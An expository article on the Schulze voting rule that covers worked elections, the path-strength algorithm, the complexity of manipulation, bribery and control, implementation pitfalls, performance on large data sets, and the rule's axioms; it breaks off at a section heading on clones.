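# The Schulze Voting Rule: How It Works, Which Axioms It Satisfies, and How Hard It Is to Manipulate

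## Ranked ballots, majority cycles and the attacks on an election

The Schulze rule elects one winner from ballots on which voters rank the candidates. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997, and several Pirate Parties and software projects, including Debian, have since adopted it. It is one of the Condorcet methods, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. These methods all elect the candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, if there is one. They differ in how they choose a winner when there isn't, which the Schulze rule does by comparing chains of pairwise majorities.

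### An election with eight voters

A ranked ballot lists the candidates from most to least preferred. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lets voters rank candidates as equals or leave some off the ballot. Unranked candidates are tied below all the ranked ones. Gaps in the numbering don't matter, so a voter who writes 1, 5 and 9 casts the same ballot as one who writes 1, 2 and 3. Most mathematical work on attacking elections assumes that every voter ranks every candidate without ties, and so does the example that follows.

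*Manipulation and Control Complexity of Schulze Voting* (Menton and Singh, 2018) uses an election with three candidates, a, b and c, and eight voters. Three voters rank a first, b second and c third, written a b c. Another three rank b c a, and the last two rank c a b.

Candidates are compared two at a time. The pairwise count of a over b is the number of voters who rank a above b. Here it is five, made up of the three a b c voters and the two c a b voters. The pairwise count of b over a is three. The margin of a over b is the first count minus the second, or 2, so the margin of b over a is −2.

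| Pair | Voters who prefer the first | Voters who prefer the second | Margin of the first over the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| b and c | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| c and a | 5 | 3 | 2 |

A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate in these pairwise comparisons. If the last two voters had ranked a b c like the first three, a would have beaten both rivals by five votes to three and been the Condorcet winner. The actual ballots produce no Condorcet winner, because a majority prefers a to b, a larger majority prefers b to c, and another majority prefers c to a. This is called a majority cycle. It appears only when the ballots are added up, since no single voter has circular preferences. Most large public elections have a Condorcet winner, but a voting rule must also choose a winner when there is none. Whichever candidate it elects in a cycle, some majority would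 have preferred somebody else.

The weighted majority graph shows the same information as a diagram, with one node for each candidate and an arrow for each margin. For this election, the graph is a triangle with corners a, b and c. The arrow from a to b is labelled 2, the one from b to c is labelled 4, and the one from c back to a is labelled 2. The arrows in the opposite directions are labelled −2, −4 and −2, and authors usually omit them. The Schulze rule uses paths along the arrows, and a path is as strong as its weakest arrow. Under this rule, a and b tie as winners and c loses.

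### Where the rule came from

Schulze described the rule on 3 October 1997 on the Election-Methods mailing list, in a thread that also discussed the problems near-identical candidates cause for older Condorcet methods. That first version worked in stages and discarded some candidates before comparing any paths. In August 1998 Schulze showed that the path comparisons cannot form a cycle, which allowed a much shorter definition. That November, after Blake Cretney had criticised the rule's tie-breaker on the list, Schulze restated the rule as a procedure that repeatedly cancels the weakest pairwise result until the cycle breaks. The first journal article, *A New Monotonic and Clone-Independent Single-Winner Election Method* (Schulze, 2003), appeared in October 2003 in *Voting matters*, a periodical on the single transferable vote. In it, Schulze defined the strength of a path by margins and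 objected to rival names such as "beatpath method" and "Schwartz sequential dropping", which are still in use, because they describe particular ways of computing the winner. The journal's *Editorial* (2003) explained to non-mathematical readers that the article starts from the Condorcet winner and tries to satisfy as many other desirable properties as possible. *A new monotonic, clone-independent* (Schulze, 2011), a fuller treatment in *Social Choice and Welfare*, proved the main properties and gave an algorithm for finding the winner. The longest account is *The Schulze Method of Voting*, which Schulze put online in April 2018 and still revises. Its nineteenth version dates from 26 October 2026.

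### Manipulation, bribery and control

Researchers classify attacks on an election by who carries them out. In manipulation, voters cast rankings that differ from their true preferences. In bribery, an outsider pays voters to change their ballots. In control, the person who runs the election, usually called the chair, changes its structure.

The eight-voter election is open to all of these attacks. Suppose that one of the two c a b voters knows how everyone else will vote. An honest ballot leaves a and b tied, and this voter prefers a to b. If they vote a c b instead, c's five-to-three lead over a becomes a four-to-four tie. No chain of majorities then leads back to a, so a wins alone. A briber who favours b could instead pay the same voter to submit c b a, which removes a's lead over b and makes b the sole winner. The voter would not do this unprompted because b is their least preferred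 candidate. The chair has the most power here, since excluding one candidate is enough to make any of the others win. Without c, a beats b; without a, b beats c; and without b, c beats a.

In a control attack, the chair may add or delete voters, add or delete candidates, or split either group and hold preliminary elections within the parts. Menton and Singh liken adding or deleting voters to registration drives and voter suppression, and adding or deleting candidates to rules on ballot access. Splitting the voters resembles gerrymandering without geographic constraints, and splitting the candidates resembles a primary or a runoff.

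The goal of a constructive attack is to make a chosen candidate win, and the goal of a destructive attack is to stop a chosen candidate from winning. Researchers study both because the destructive version of an attack may be easy to plan even where the constructive version is hard.

Papers differ on whether a candidate who ties for first counts as a winner. Menton and Singh use the nonunique-winner model, in which every tied candidate wins. *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze’s Rule and Ranked Pairs*, by Parkes and Xia, uses the unique-winner model, in which a candidate has to win alone. In the tie between a and b, a constructive attacker who backs a has already succeeded in the nonunique-winner model but not in the unique-winner model. A destructive attacker who opposes a has succeeded in the unique-winner model, because a does not win alone, but still has to push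 a out of the tie in the nonunique-winner model. Results from one model do not automatically carry over to the other, so comparing two papers on the Schulze rule requires checking which model each uses.

### Computational difficulty as a defence

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that in some elections a voter can get a better result by casting a false ballot. It applies to every voting rule that always names a single winner, makes it possible for any of at least three candidates to win, and does not simply follow one fixed voter.

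Changing the voting rule therefore cannot eliminate manipulation. In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) suggested that an election can still be protected if voters cannot work out which false ballot would help them. They presented a rule under which the winner is easy to compute, but it is computationally hard for a voter who knows the other ballots to work out how to exploit that knowledge. They also pointed out that many standard rules lack this obstacle. In 1992 they extended the approach to control by the chair.

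"Hard" here refers to how the number of steps an algorithm takes grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if that number grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. Finding the Schulze winner from the pairwise counts takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the cube of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates multiplies the work by about eight. Trying every possible false ballot soon becomes impractical, because ten candidates allow 3,628,800 different rankings and twenty allow about 2.4 quintillion. A manipulator with many candidates to rank needs a better method, and the question is whether a fast one exists.

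P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The manipulation problem for the Schulze rule is in NP, because anyone who has the right false ballots can confirm that they work by counting the election. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem or proved that no such algorithm exists.

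In the literature on elections, a voting rule is immune to an attack if the attack can never change the result, and susceptible otherwise. A susceptible rule is vulnerable if a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether the attack will succeed in a given election, and resistant if that decision is NP-hard. An attack on a resistant rule can still succeed, because resistance means only that it is hard in the worst case to tell when and how. Parkes and Xia concede that this is only a worst-case barrier, but argue that it is better than no barrier.

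To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually start from another problem known to be hard. A common choice is 3SAT. Its input is a logical formula made of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or", where a literal is a variable or its negation. An example with two clauses is "x or y or not z" together with "not x or not y or z". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true. In the example, setting x to true and y to false makes both clauses true, whatever z is. The answer is rarely so easy to see with hundreds of variables and clauses, and 3SAT is NP-complete.

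A reduction from 3SAT to an attack is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any formula into an election where the attack succeeds exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast method for planning the attack would therefore give a fast method for solving 3SAT and, through it, every problem in NP. Menton and Singh give such a reduction for a chair who adds candidates to make a candidate p win. Each clause becomes a candidate who beats p by 2. Each variable supplies two spare candidates, one for "true" and one for "false", whom the chair may add to the ballot. Each spare beats by 4 every clause candidate whose clause is satisfied by that truth value. Adding the spare therefore creates a path of strength 4 from p to each of those clause candidates, which outweighs p's direct defeat by 2. Other candidates prevent p from winning if the chair adds both spares for a variable, or neither. The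 chair can therefore make p win only by choosing one truth value for each variable so that every clause is satisfied, which is the 3SAT problem.

### From a graph back to ballots

The reduction just described specifies the margins between candidates but not the ballots. The proof works only if some set of ballots produces those margins. David McGarvey showed how to construct such ballots in 1953, and nearly every hardness proof for the Schulze rule depends on his result.

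The construction raises one margin at a time. To raise the margin of a over b among five candidates, a to e, it adds one ballot that ranks a b c d e and another that ranks e d c a b. Both place a above b, so that margin rises by 2. The two ballots rank every other pair in opposite orders, so all other margins stay the same. In Parkes and Xia's version for any number of candidates, the first ballot puts the chosen pair at the top and the rest below in some order. The second puts the rest at the top in reverse order and the chosen pair at the bottom in the same order as before.

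Starting from no ballots, one can build any graph whose weights are all even by repeating this step. The triangle from the eight-voter election is an example. The margin of 2 for a over b takes one pair of ballots, a b c and c a b. The margin of 2 for c over a takes c a b and b c a. The margin of 4 for b over c takes two pairs, each with one b c a and one a b c. Together these make three ballots of a b c, three of b c a and two of c a b, which is the original election.

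The restriction to even weights arises because a ballot without ties moves every margin up or down by 1, so an even number of voters gives even margins and an odd number gives odd ones. If one of the b c a voters does not vote, for example, the margins of 2, 4 and 2 become 3, 3 and 1. To reach odd targets, *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) starts with a single arbitrary ballot and then adds pairs as before. The exact condition is that the weights must be all even or all odd, and that they must be even if any two candidates tie, since a tie is a margin of zero. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) credits this condition to a later author, Debord. If a graph mixes odd and even weights, doubling them makes them all even. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete*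 (2026) does this for a different voting rule, and it also works for the Schulze rule because doubling every margin does not change which of two paths is stronger.

A reduction also has to run in polynomial time, so the number of ballots matters. If only the direction of each majority counts, McGarvey's method needs at most n(n−1) voters for n candidates, and *Tournaments determined by three and five voters* (2026) lists later constructions that need far fewer. If the sizes count too and the margins are even, the number of ballots equals the sum of the positive margins. The reduction for adding candidates uses no margin above 4, so an election with 50 candidates needs at most 4,900 ballots.

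## Computing the winner, step by step

In the weighted majority graph, a path from a to b is a sequence of arrows that starts at a, ends at b and visits no candidate twice. Its strength is the smallest margin among its arrows. S(a,b) is the strength of the strongest path from a to b. The arrow from a to b is itself a path, so S(a,b) is at least a's margin over b.

Candidate a has the stronger path against b if S(a,b) is greater than S(b,a). Candidate a is a Schulze winner if no other candidate has the stronger path against a, meaning that S(a,b) is at least S(b,a) for every other candidate b.

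### An election with 45 voters

Schulze works through an election with five candidates, a to e, and these ballots:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 5 | a c b e d |
| 5 | a d e c b |
| 8 | b e d a c |
| 3 | c a b e d |
| 7 | c a e b d |
| 2 | c b a d e |
| 7 | d c e b a |
| 8 | e b a d c |

The next table shows the pairwise counts, with the margins in brackets.

| | over a | over b | over c | over d | over e |
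|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 20 (−5) | 26 (7) | 30 (15) | 22 (−1) |
| b | 25 (5) | – | 16 (−13) | 33 (21) | 18 (−9) |
| c | 19 (−7) | 29 (13) | – | 17 (−11) | 24 (3) |
| d | 15 (−15) | 12 (−21) | 28 (11) | – | 14 (−17) |
| e | 23 (1) | 27 (9) | 21 (−3) | 31 (17) | – |

Every row contains a negative margin, so there is no Condorcet winner. Candidate e comes closest and loses only to c, by 24 votes to 21.

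Take a and b. In the direct comparison b wins by 5. But four paths of majorities lead from a to b:

- a → c → b has margins of 7 and 13, so its strength is 7.
- a → c → e → b has margins of 7, 3 and 9, so its strength is 3.
- a → d → c → b has margins of 15, 11 and 13, so its strength is 11.
- a → d → c → e → b has margins of 15, 11, 3 and 9, so its strength is 3.

The best of these gives S(a,b) = 11. In the other direction, the direct arrow from b to a has strength 5, and the only other path of majorities, b → d → c → e → a, has strength 1. So S(b,a) = 5, and a has the stronger path against b despite losing to b head to head. The same work for every pair produces the table of strengths:

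| | to a | to b | to c | to d | to e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from a | – | 11 | 11 | 15 | 3 |
| from b | 5 | – | 11 | 21 | 3 |
| from c | 5 | 13 | – | 13 | 3 |
| from d | 5 | 11 | 11 | – | 3 |
| from e | 5 | 11 | 11 | 17 | – |

One candidate ranks above another if its entry in the table is larger than the mirror entry across the diagonal. Candidate e has strengths of 5, 11, 11 and 17 against the others, who each have 3 against e, so e wins. Candidate a has 11, 11 and 15 against b, c and d, who each have 5 against a. Candidate c has 13 against both b and d, who each have 11 against c. Candidate b has 21 against d, who has 11 against b. The full ranking is e, a, c, b, d. Schulze prints both vote counts instead of the margin, so a strength of 11 appears in the original tables as (28,17).

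Two facts are enough to confirm that e wins, without the whole table. First, the only majority against e is c's, with a margin of 3, so no path to e can be stronger than 3. Second, the path e → d → c → b → a, with margins of 17, 11, 13 and 5, passes through all the other candidates, so e reaches each of them with a strength of at least 5. An election officer could publish these two facts with the result, and any voter could check them against the table of pairwise counts.

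### The algorithm

Listing every path by hand soon becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. The usual program adapts the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a 1962 method for finding the best routes between every pair of points in a network. In the pseudocode below, N[i][j] is the number of voters who rank i above j.

```
for each pair of different candidates i, j:
    S[i][j] = N[i][j] - N[j][i]

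for each candidate k:                  # k must be the outer loop
    for each candidate i other than k:
        for each candidate j other than i and k:
            S[i][j] = max( S[i][j], min( S[i][k], S[k][j] ) )

for each candidate i:
    i is a winner if S[i][j] >= S[j][i] for every other j
```

At the start, S[i][j] holds only the strength of the direct arrow from i to j. Each round of the outer loop allows one more candidate, k, as an intermediate stop. A path from i to j through k consists of a path from i to k and a path from k to j, and it is as strong as the weaker of the two. S already holds the best strengths for both parts using the earlier stops, so one comparison shows whether going through k gives a stronger path. After the loop has used every candidate as k, S[i][j] holds the strength of the strongest path from i to j.

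In the 45-voter election, S[a][b] starts at −5 and stays there when the program allows a and then b as stops. It rises to 7 when c is allowed, because of the path a → c → b, and to 11 when d is allowed, because the program has already found a path from d to b through c. Allowing e changes nothing.

With C candidates, the three nested loops perform C × (C−1) × (C−2) comparisons, so their running time is cubic. Five candidates need 60 comparisons and twenty need 6,840. Counting the ballots takes additional steps, proportional to the number of voters times the square of the number of candidates. In an election with many voters and few candidates, counting is nearly all of the computation.

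To print the paths as well as their strengths, the program can store, for each pair i and j, the last candidate before j on the best path found so far. This entry starts as i. Whenever a route through k improves S[i][j], the program replaces this entry with the one stored for k and j. Following the entries backwards from j to i recovers the path.

### Why there is always a winner

Majorities can run in a circle, so it is not obvious that stronger paths cannot. If a had the stronger path against b, b against c, and c against a, the rule might elect nobody. Schulze's proof that this never happens rests on one observation. Joining a path from x to y to a path from y to z gives a route from x to z. If the route visits a candidate twice, cutting out the loop leaves a path that is at least as strong. Therefore, for any three candidates,

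S(x,z) ≥ min( S(x,y), S(y,z) ).

Now suppose that S(a,b) > S(b,a) and S(b,c) > S(c,b). The claim is that S(a,c) > S(c,a). There are two cases.

If S(a,b) ≥ S(b,c), joining the paths from a to b and from b to c gives S(a,c) ≥ S(b,c). Joining the paths from c to a and from a to b shows that S(c,b) is at least the smaller of S(c,a) and S(a,b). But S(a,b) is greater than S(c,b), because S(a,b) ≥ S(b,c) > S(c,b). The smaller of the two must then be S(c,a), so S(c,a) ≤ S(c,b). Putting these together,

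S(c,a) ≤ S(c,b) < S(b,c) ≤ S(a,c).

If S(a,b) < S(b,c), joining the paths from a to b and from b to c gives S(a,c) ≥ S(a,b). Joining the paths from b to c and from c to a shows that S(b,a) is at least the smaller of S(b,c) and S(c,a). Here S(b,c) is greater than S(b,a), so S(c,a) ≤ S(b,a), and

S(c,a) ≤ S(b,a) < S(a,b) ≤ S(a,c).

In both cases a has the stronger path against c. To find a winner, we can start with any candidate and move to someone who has the stronger path against them, repeating until nobody does. This search must end because there are finitely many candidates and transitivity rules out returning to an earlier one.

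Ties are not transitive. In the eight-voter election, where a and b both win, a ties with both b and c at path strength 2, yet b has the stronger path against c, by 4 to 2. A program therefore cannot always print the result as a ranking with shared places, but it can always print the set of winners.

### Dropping the weakest defeats

The same winners come out of a procedure that never computes a path strength and is easier to follow on paper. It uses the Schwartz set, named after the political scientist Thomas Schwartz. A candidate x belongs to this set if, whenever a chain of majorities leads from some candidate y to x, another chain leads from x back to y. The procedure has three steps:

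1. Find the Schwartz set of the remaining candidates and discard everyone else.
2. If no remaining candidate defeats another, stop. Those who remain are the Schulze winners.
3. Otherwise, turn the defeat with the smallest margin into a tie. If several defeats share that margin, do this to all of them. Go back to step 1.

In the 45-voter election, chains of majorities connect all five candidates in both directions, so step 1 discards nobody. The smallest margin is e's win over a, by 1, and everyone is still connected after it is cancelled. The next smallest is c's win over e, by 3. Once that is cancelled too, nobody defeats e, but e still defeats b and d, and chains of majorities lead from them to a and c, so the Schwartz set is now e alone.

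Step 1 alone can rule out many of the candidates. In February 2011 the Berlin Pirate Party used the Schulze rule to choose the top candidate on its list for the city parliament. Schulze reports that the election had seven candidates and 106 valid ballots, and that the Schwartz set contained only three of the candidates.

The procedure agrees with the path definition because cancelling every margin up to some value t leaves only the arrows stronger than t. A chain then leads from y to x exactly when S(y,x) > t. Candidate x drops out when a chain leads from some y to x but none leads back, which means that S(y,x) > t ≥ S(x,y). Discarding candidates does not change the result, since a discarded candidate never lies on a chain leading to a survivor.

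Specialists had long known of this connection, and Schulze described it in 2003 without a full proof. In *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set*, Goto, Nakada and Fujishige (2026) gave what they believe is the first formal proof. Their algorithm, SuccessiveDicut, starts from the pairwise counts instead of the margins and assumes that every voter ranks every candidate. Each pair of candidates therefore begins with two arrows, one for the majority and one for the minority, unless the vote was unanimous. The algorithm first discards any candidate whom another candidate can reach by a chain of arrows when no chain leads back. It then repeatedly deletes the arrows with the lowest count and applies the same test, until no arrows are left.

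On the 45-voter ballots, the algorithm first deletes the ten minority arrows, with counts from 12 to 22, which eliminates no candidates. It then deletes the arrow from e to a, with 23 votes, and the one from c to e, with 24. No arrow now leads to e, so the algorithm discards the other four candidates. The name refers to this step, because a dicut, or directed cut, is a set of arrows that all run from one group of candidates to another, with none running back. Goto and colleagues also suggest deleting all the minority arrows at the start, which makes the method nearly the same as the three steps above.

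### Incomplete ballots and equal ranks

When every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, the two counts for any pair add up to the number of voters. A larger winning count then always means a larger margin, so either can measure the strength of an arrow without changing the result. If voters can leave candidates unranked or rank them equally, the two measures can order the arrows differently, and an organisation has to choose between them before the election.

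Under margins, the strength of a victory is the difference between the two counts. Under winning votes, it is the number of voters on the winning side. If two victories have the same number of winning votes, Schulze treats the one with fewer votes against it as stronger. Any victory is stronger than any tie, and any tie is stronger than any defeat.

The choice can matter a lot, as in the following election with nine voters. Three rank a b c, two rank b c a, one ranks c a b, and three rank only c. The last three prefer c to a and b but express no preference between those two.

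| Comparison | Votes | Margin | Winning votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 4 to 2 | 2 | 4 |
| b over c | 5 to 4 | 1 | 5 |
| c over a | 6 to 3 | 3 | 6 |

The three candidates form a majority cycle, so the Schulze winner is the one with the weakest defeat. Under margins, the weakest defeat is b's win over c, so c is elected. Under winning votes, it is a's win over b, so b is elected.

Both outcomes are defensible. Electing b, the winning-votes outcome, overrules four voters who preferred a, while electing c overrules five who preferred b. But those five outnumbered their opponents by only one (5 to 4), while the four outnumbered theirs by two (4 to 2). Margins takes the size of the lead into account and treats a voter who leaves two candidates unranked as neutral between them. Some axioms hold under only one of the two measures.

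Schulze also defines strength by the ratio of the two counts and, separately, by losing votes, which ranks results first by how few voters opposed them. The model bylaws at the end of the paper use margins. The choice does not always matter. In the Berlin nomination, margins, ratios and winning votes all put the seven candidates in the same order.

### Breaking ties

More than one candidate can win only if at least two arrows have equal strength. Suppose that all the strengths differ and that a and b both win. The strongest path from a to b and the strongest path from b to a must then share their weakest arrow, say from c to d. The part of the second path after d contains only stronger arrows, so the strongest path from d to a is stronger than the strongest path from a to d, and a cannot be a winner. Equal strengths become rarer as the electorate grows, and Schulze proves that the share of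 possible elections without a unique winner tends to zero for any fixed number of candidates.

Ties are a real possibility in a committee or a small association, so the rules should specify in advance how to break them. Schulze's tie-breaking method puts the ballots in a random order and goes through them one at a time until it finds a voter who agrees with one of two equally strong arrows and disagrees with the other. The arrow that voter agrees with counts as the stronger. A random order of the candidates settles any ties that remain. If the bylaws give the chair a casting vote, the chair's ballot goes first.

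In the eight-voter election, the tie arises because a's win over b and c's win over a both have a margin of 2. A voter who ranks the candidates a b c agrees with the first result and disagrees with the second. If such a ballot comes first, the arrow from a to b becomes the stronger of the two, and a wins. If a b c a ballot comes first, the arrow from c to a becomes stronger, and b wins. A c a b ballot agrees with both results, so it doesn't break the tie and the next ballot is used. Three voters rank the candidates a b c and three rank them b c a, so a and b are equally likely to win.

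A simpler procedure would draw one ballot and elect whichever of the tied candidates it ranks higher. In this election, it would elect a with a probability of five in eight, because the two c a b voters also prefer a to b. Bylaws that only say "by random ballot" do not specify which procedure to use.

An organisation that needs a full ranking, for example to fill a party list, may also have to break ties further down, which can occur even when all the arrows differ in strength. In another of Schulze's examples, with 63 voters, d wins outright, but a and b tie. The strongest paths from a to b and from b to a are equally strong because they share the same weakest arrow, c's win over d by 36 votes to 27. To break the tie, the program ignores that arrow and compares the strongest paths that remain. Here these are the direct arrows between a and b, so a ranks above b by 33 votes to 30. If the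 remaining paths also share their weakest arrow, the program ignores that one too and repeats the comparison.

### Programming errors and how to catch them

The best-known mistake is to put the three loops in the wrong order. Schulze warns that the intermediate candidate, k, must be in the outermost loop, since otherwise a single pass may miss the strongest path. In the 45-voter election, a program that takes the candidates alphabetically and puts k in the innermost loop reports S(a,b) as 7 instead of 11. Every other strength and the final ranking are still correct, so a test that checks only the winner won't catch the mistake.

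The same mistake can change the result with only four candidates. Suppose a beats c, c beats d, and d beats b, each by 6, while b beats a, b beats c, and d beats a, each by 2. Candidate a should win because it has a path of strength 6 to every other candidate, and no path back to a is stronger than 2. The faulty program examines the paths from a to b before it has found the path from a to d through c. It therefore computes S(a,b) as −2 and eliminates a, along with the other three candidates. The transitivity proof guarantees at least one winner, so an empty list of winners always indicates an error.

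Running the triple loop a second time on its own output catches every case of this mistake. If any entry changes, the first pass was incomplete. Otherwise, all the strengths are correct for the margins supplied. Schulze also prints all 60 comparisons for the 45-voter election, 21 of which change an entry, so a programmer can check a faulty run against them line by line.

Other mistakes appear only with incomplete ballots or equal ranks. One is to implement winning votes by copying the raw pairwise counts into S, including those of the losing sides. Suppose that two voters rank a and b equal first and c last, two rank c first and the others equal, two rank a over b over c, and one ranks b over c over a. Candidate a beats b by two votes to one and c by four to three, and is the Condorcet winner. With raw counts, the path b → c → a has strength 3, even though c lost to a. The strongest path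 from a to b has strength only 2, so the program wrongly elects b. Entering zero for the losing side of each comparison, and for both sides of a tie, before starting the loops fixes the error.

Another mistake is to ignore unranked candidates instead of placing them below the ranked ones. In the nine-voter election, the three ballots that list only c would then have no effect. Candidates a and c would tie at three votes each, and a would win. The election is therefore a convenient test, since c should win under margins, b should win under winning votes, and a should never win.

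Swapping the rows and columns of the table of counts reverses the ranking, which puts d first in the 45-voter election. The eight-voter election is a test of how a program handles ties. A program that requires the winner to have a strictly stronger path against every other candidate finds no winner there. A program that uses the Schwartz-set procedure but cancels only one of the two smallest defeats elects a or b alone, depending on which defeat it cancels.

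The path algorithm and the Schwartz-set procedure share almost no code, so running both on thousands of random elections and comparing the winners is a good general check. For organisations that need stronger assurance, Schulze cites work since 2017 on verifying the method with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

### How fast it runs

With a few dozen candidates, any of these methods finishes almost instantly on an ordinary computer. Speed matters when the candidates are songs, products or search results and number in the thousands.

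Checking whether a single candidate wins takes fewer steps than finding all the strengths. The number of steps is proportional to the square of the number of candidates, because only the paths to and from that candidate matter. Schulze uses this check in a shortcut based on minimax, the rule that elects the candidate whose worst pairwise defeat is smallest. The two rules nearly always agree in random simulations, so a program can check the minimax winner first and usually needs little further computation.

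Goto and colleagues put the worst-case running time of the best general path algorithms at about m^2.69 for m candidates, compared with m^3 for Floyd–Warshall. They credit the fastest known method for finding the winners to Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu (2021), whose randomized algorithm has an expected running time proportional to m² log⁴ m. There is little room for improvement, because reading all the margins already takes about m² steps. SuccessiveDicut, in its basic form, takes time proportional to m³ log m, so it is more useful for explaining the rule than for computing winners quickly.

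Dividing the work among many processors can also save time. Csar, Lackner and Pichler (2018) proved in *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* that deciding whether a given candidate is a Schulze winner is NL-complete. NL is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess, and these problems are well suited to parallel computation. Here the computer can guess a path one candidate at a time, remembering only the current candidate and the required strength.

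They contrast this with ranked pairs, Tideman's rule, which locks in pairwise results from the largest margin down and skips any that would create a cycle. Whether it keeps a result can depend on every earlier decision. Finding the ranked pairs winner under a fixed tie-breaking order is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in P to split across processors. The original proof was wrong. Fitzsimmons, Hassan and Hemaspaandra found the error and supplied the correct proof in the 2025 update.

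Csar and colleagues also built a parallel program and tested it on Spotify's daily charts for 2017. Each song was a candidate, and each country's chart for one day was a ballot. The program first eliminates every candidate whose heaviest defeat has a larger margin than any of their victories. Such a candidate cannot win, because the opponent who inflicted that defeat must have the stronger path between the two. In the four data sets, this step left between 8 and 12 of the thousands of songs undecided.

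| Data set | Candidates | Floyd–Warshall | New program, one core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, top 150 | 9,698 | 71 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Europe, top 200 | 12,250 | 143 minutes | 42 minutes |
| World, top 150 | 14,187 | 221 minutes | 64 minutes |
| World, top 200 | 18,407 | stopped after 5 hours | 105 minutes |

With four machines using eight cores each, the new program finished every data set in under six and a half minutes. Csar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favors their program, because it finds only the winners while Floyd–Warshall produces the whole ranking. Running the program repeatedly and removing the winners each time gives the top few places, which are often all that a chart or recommendation system needs.

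## What the rule guarantees

In voting theory, a rule satisfies an axiom only if it has a particular property in every possible election. Most of the proofs for the Schulze rule are short because the rule depends only on path strengths, which a change to the ballots can affect in only a few ways.

In his proofs, Schulze assumes that an arrow becomes stronger when it gains supporters or loses opponents, and that every victory is stronger than every tie and every tie stronger than every defeat. Margins and winning votes both meet these conditions, so nearly all the guarantees hold under either measure, even if voters leave candidates unranked. The exceptions are Woodall's plurality criterion, symmetric completion and two related properties.

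Because the rule uses only pairwise counts, it treats all voters alike and all candidates alike. For the same reason, adding a ballot that ranks every candidate equal doesn't change the result, and neither does copying every ballot ten times.

### Condorcet winners and losers

A Condorcet winner always wins alone under the Schulze rule. Electing anyone else would overrule a majority that preferred the Condorcet winner. Suppose that a beats every other candidate. The arrow from a to any rival b is a victory, so S(a,b) is positive. Every path from b to a ends with an arrow into a, and all such arrows are defeats, so S(b,a) is negative.

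For a similar reason, the Schulze rule never elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses every pairwise comparison. Every path from a Condorcet loser starts with a defeat, while each rival has a direct victory over that candidate.

A weak Condorcet winner, meaning a candidate who beats or ties with every other candidate, is always among the Schulze winners but may have to share the victory. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) points out that no path to such a candidate can have positive strength. Nobody can therefore have the stronger path against them. Suppose a ties with b, c and d, while b beats c by 6, c beats d by 4 and d beats b by 2. All the strongest paths to and from a have strength 0, and b has the stronger path against both c and d, so a and b both win.

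Candidate b shares the victory despite losing to d, even though a lost to nobody. Candidate a ties with everyone, and would still do so if every voter reversed their ballot. A rule that elected only a in both cases would name the same candidate as the best and the worst. The Schulze rule therefore gives a weaker guarantee that anyone else who wins must at least tie with every weak Condorcet winner.

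### The Smith set

The Smith set is the smallest group of candidates who each beat everyone outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that candidate. Otherwise it contains the candidates in the cycle at the top. The Schulze winner always comes from this set. The proof applies the previous argument to a group. Each member beats each outsider directly, but any path from an outsider to a member must follow an arrow into the group, and every such arrow is a defeat.

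If more than half the voters rank all of a party or faction's candidates above everyone else, one of those candidates wins. The voters do not have to coordinate or agree on the order within the group.

The rule also satisfies a related axiom, independence of Smith-dominated candidates. The winners stay the same when a candidate outside the Smith set, who has no chance of winning, joins or leaves the election. Consider two members of the set, e and f, and suppose that e has the stronger path to the other. At least one of the two direct arrows between them is a victory or a tie, so e's path is at least as strong as a tie. Any path through an outsider includes a defeat, so e's path does not use one. Removing an outsider therefore leaves e's path intact and cannot strengthen any path from f to e. If e and f have equally strong paths, neither path uses an outsider, for the same reason.

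The winner also comes from the Schwartz set, which can be smaller than the Smith set when some pairs of candidates tie. It was smaller in the Berlin Pirate Party's nomination, where two pairwise ties put all seven candidates in the Smith set.

### Unanimity and added support

The Schulze rule satisfies the Pareto criterion, which means that a candidate b cannot win if every voter prefers some other candidate a to b. In that case the arrow from a to b has the greatest possible strength, so b could avoid losing to a only if every arrow on some path from b back to a were also unanimous. Every voter would then rank each candidate on that path above the next, and therefore b above a, which contradicts their preference for a over b.

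A second version covers voters who rank a and b equally. If nobody prefers b to a, then b can win only if a wins too. Swapping the ends of any path from b to a gives a path from a to b through the same candidates in the same order. Candidate a does at least as well as b against the first candidate in between, and the last one does at least as well against b as against a, so the new path is at least as strong as the old one. The same substitution works for paths to and from other candidates. If nobody prefers b to a and ties are broken by Schulze's method, a single voter who prefers a to b is enough to rule b out.

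The Schulze rule is monotonic, which means that a winning candidate a still wins if some voters move a up their ballots and leave the order of the other candidates unchanged. This change can only strengthen arrows from a and weaken arrows to a, and it doesn't affect any other arrows. Since a path visits no candidate twice, a path that starts at a never uses an arrow to a, so none of a's paths lose strength. For the same reason, no path to a gains strength. Schulze also proves a stricter version, in which raising a winner on some ballots never creates additional winners.

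This guarantee covers voters who change their ballots, but not new voters who rank candidate *a* first or voters who stay home.

### Independence of clones

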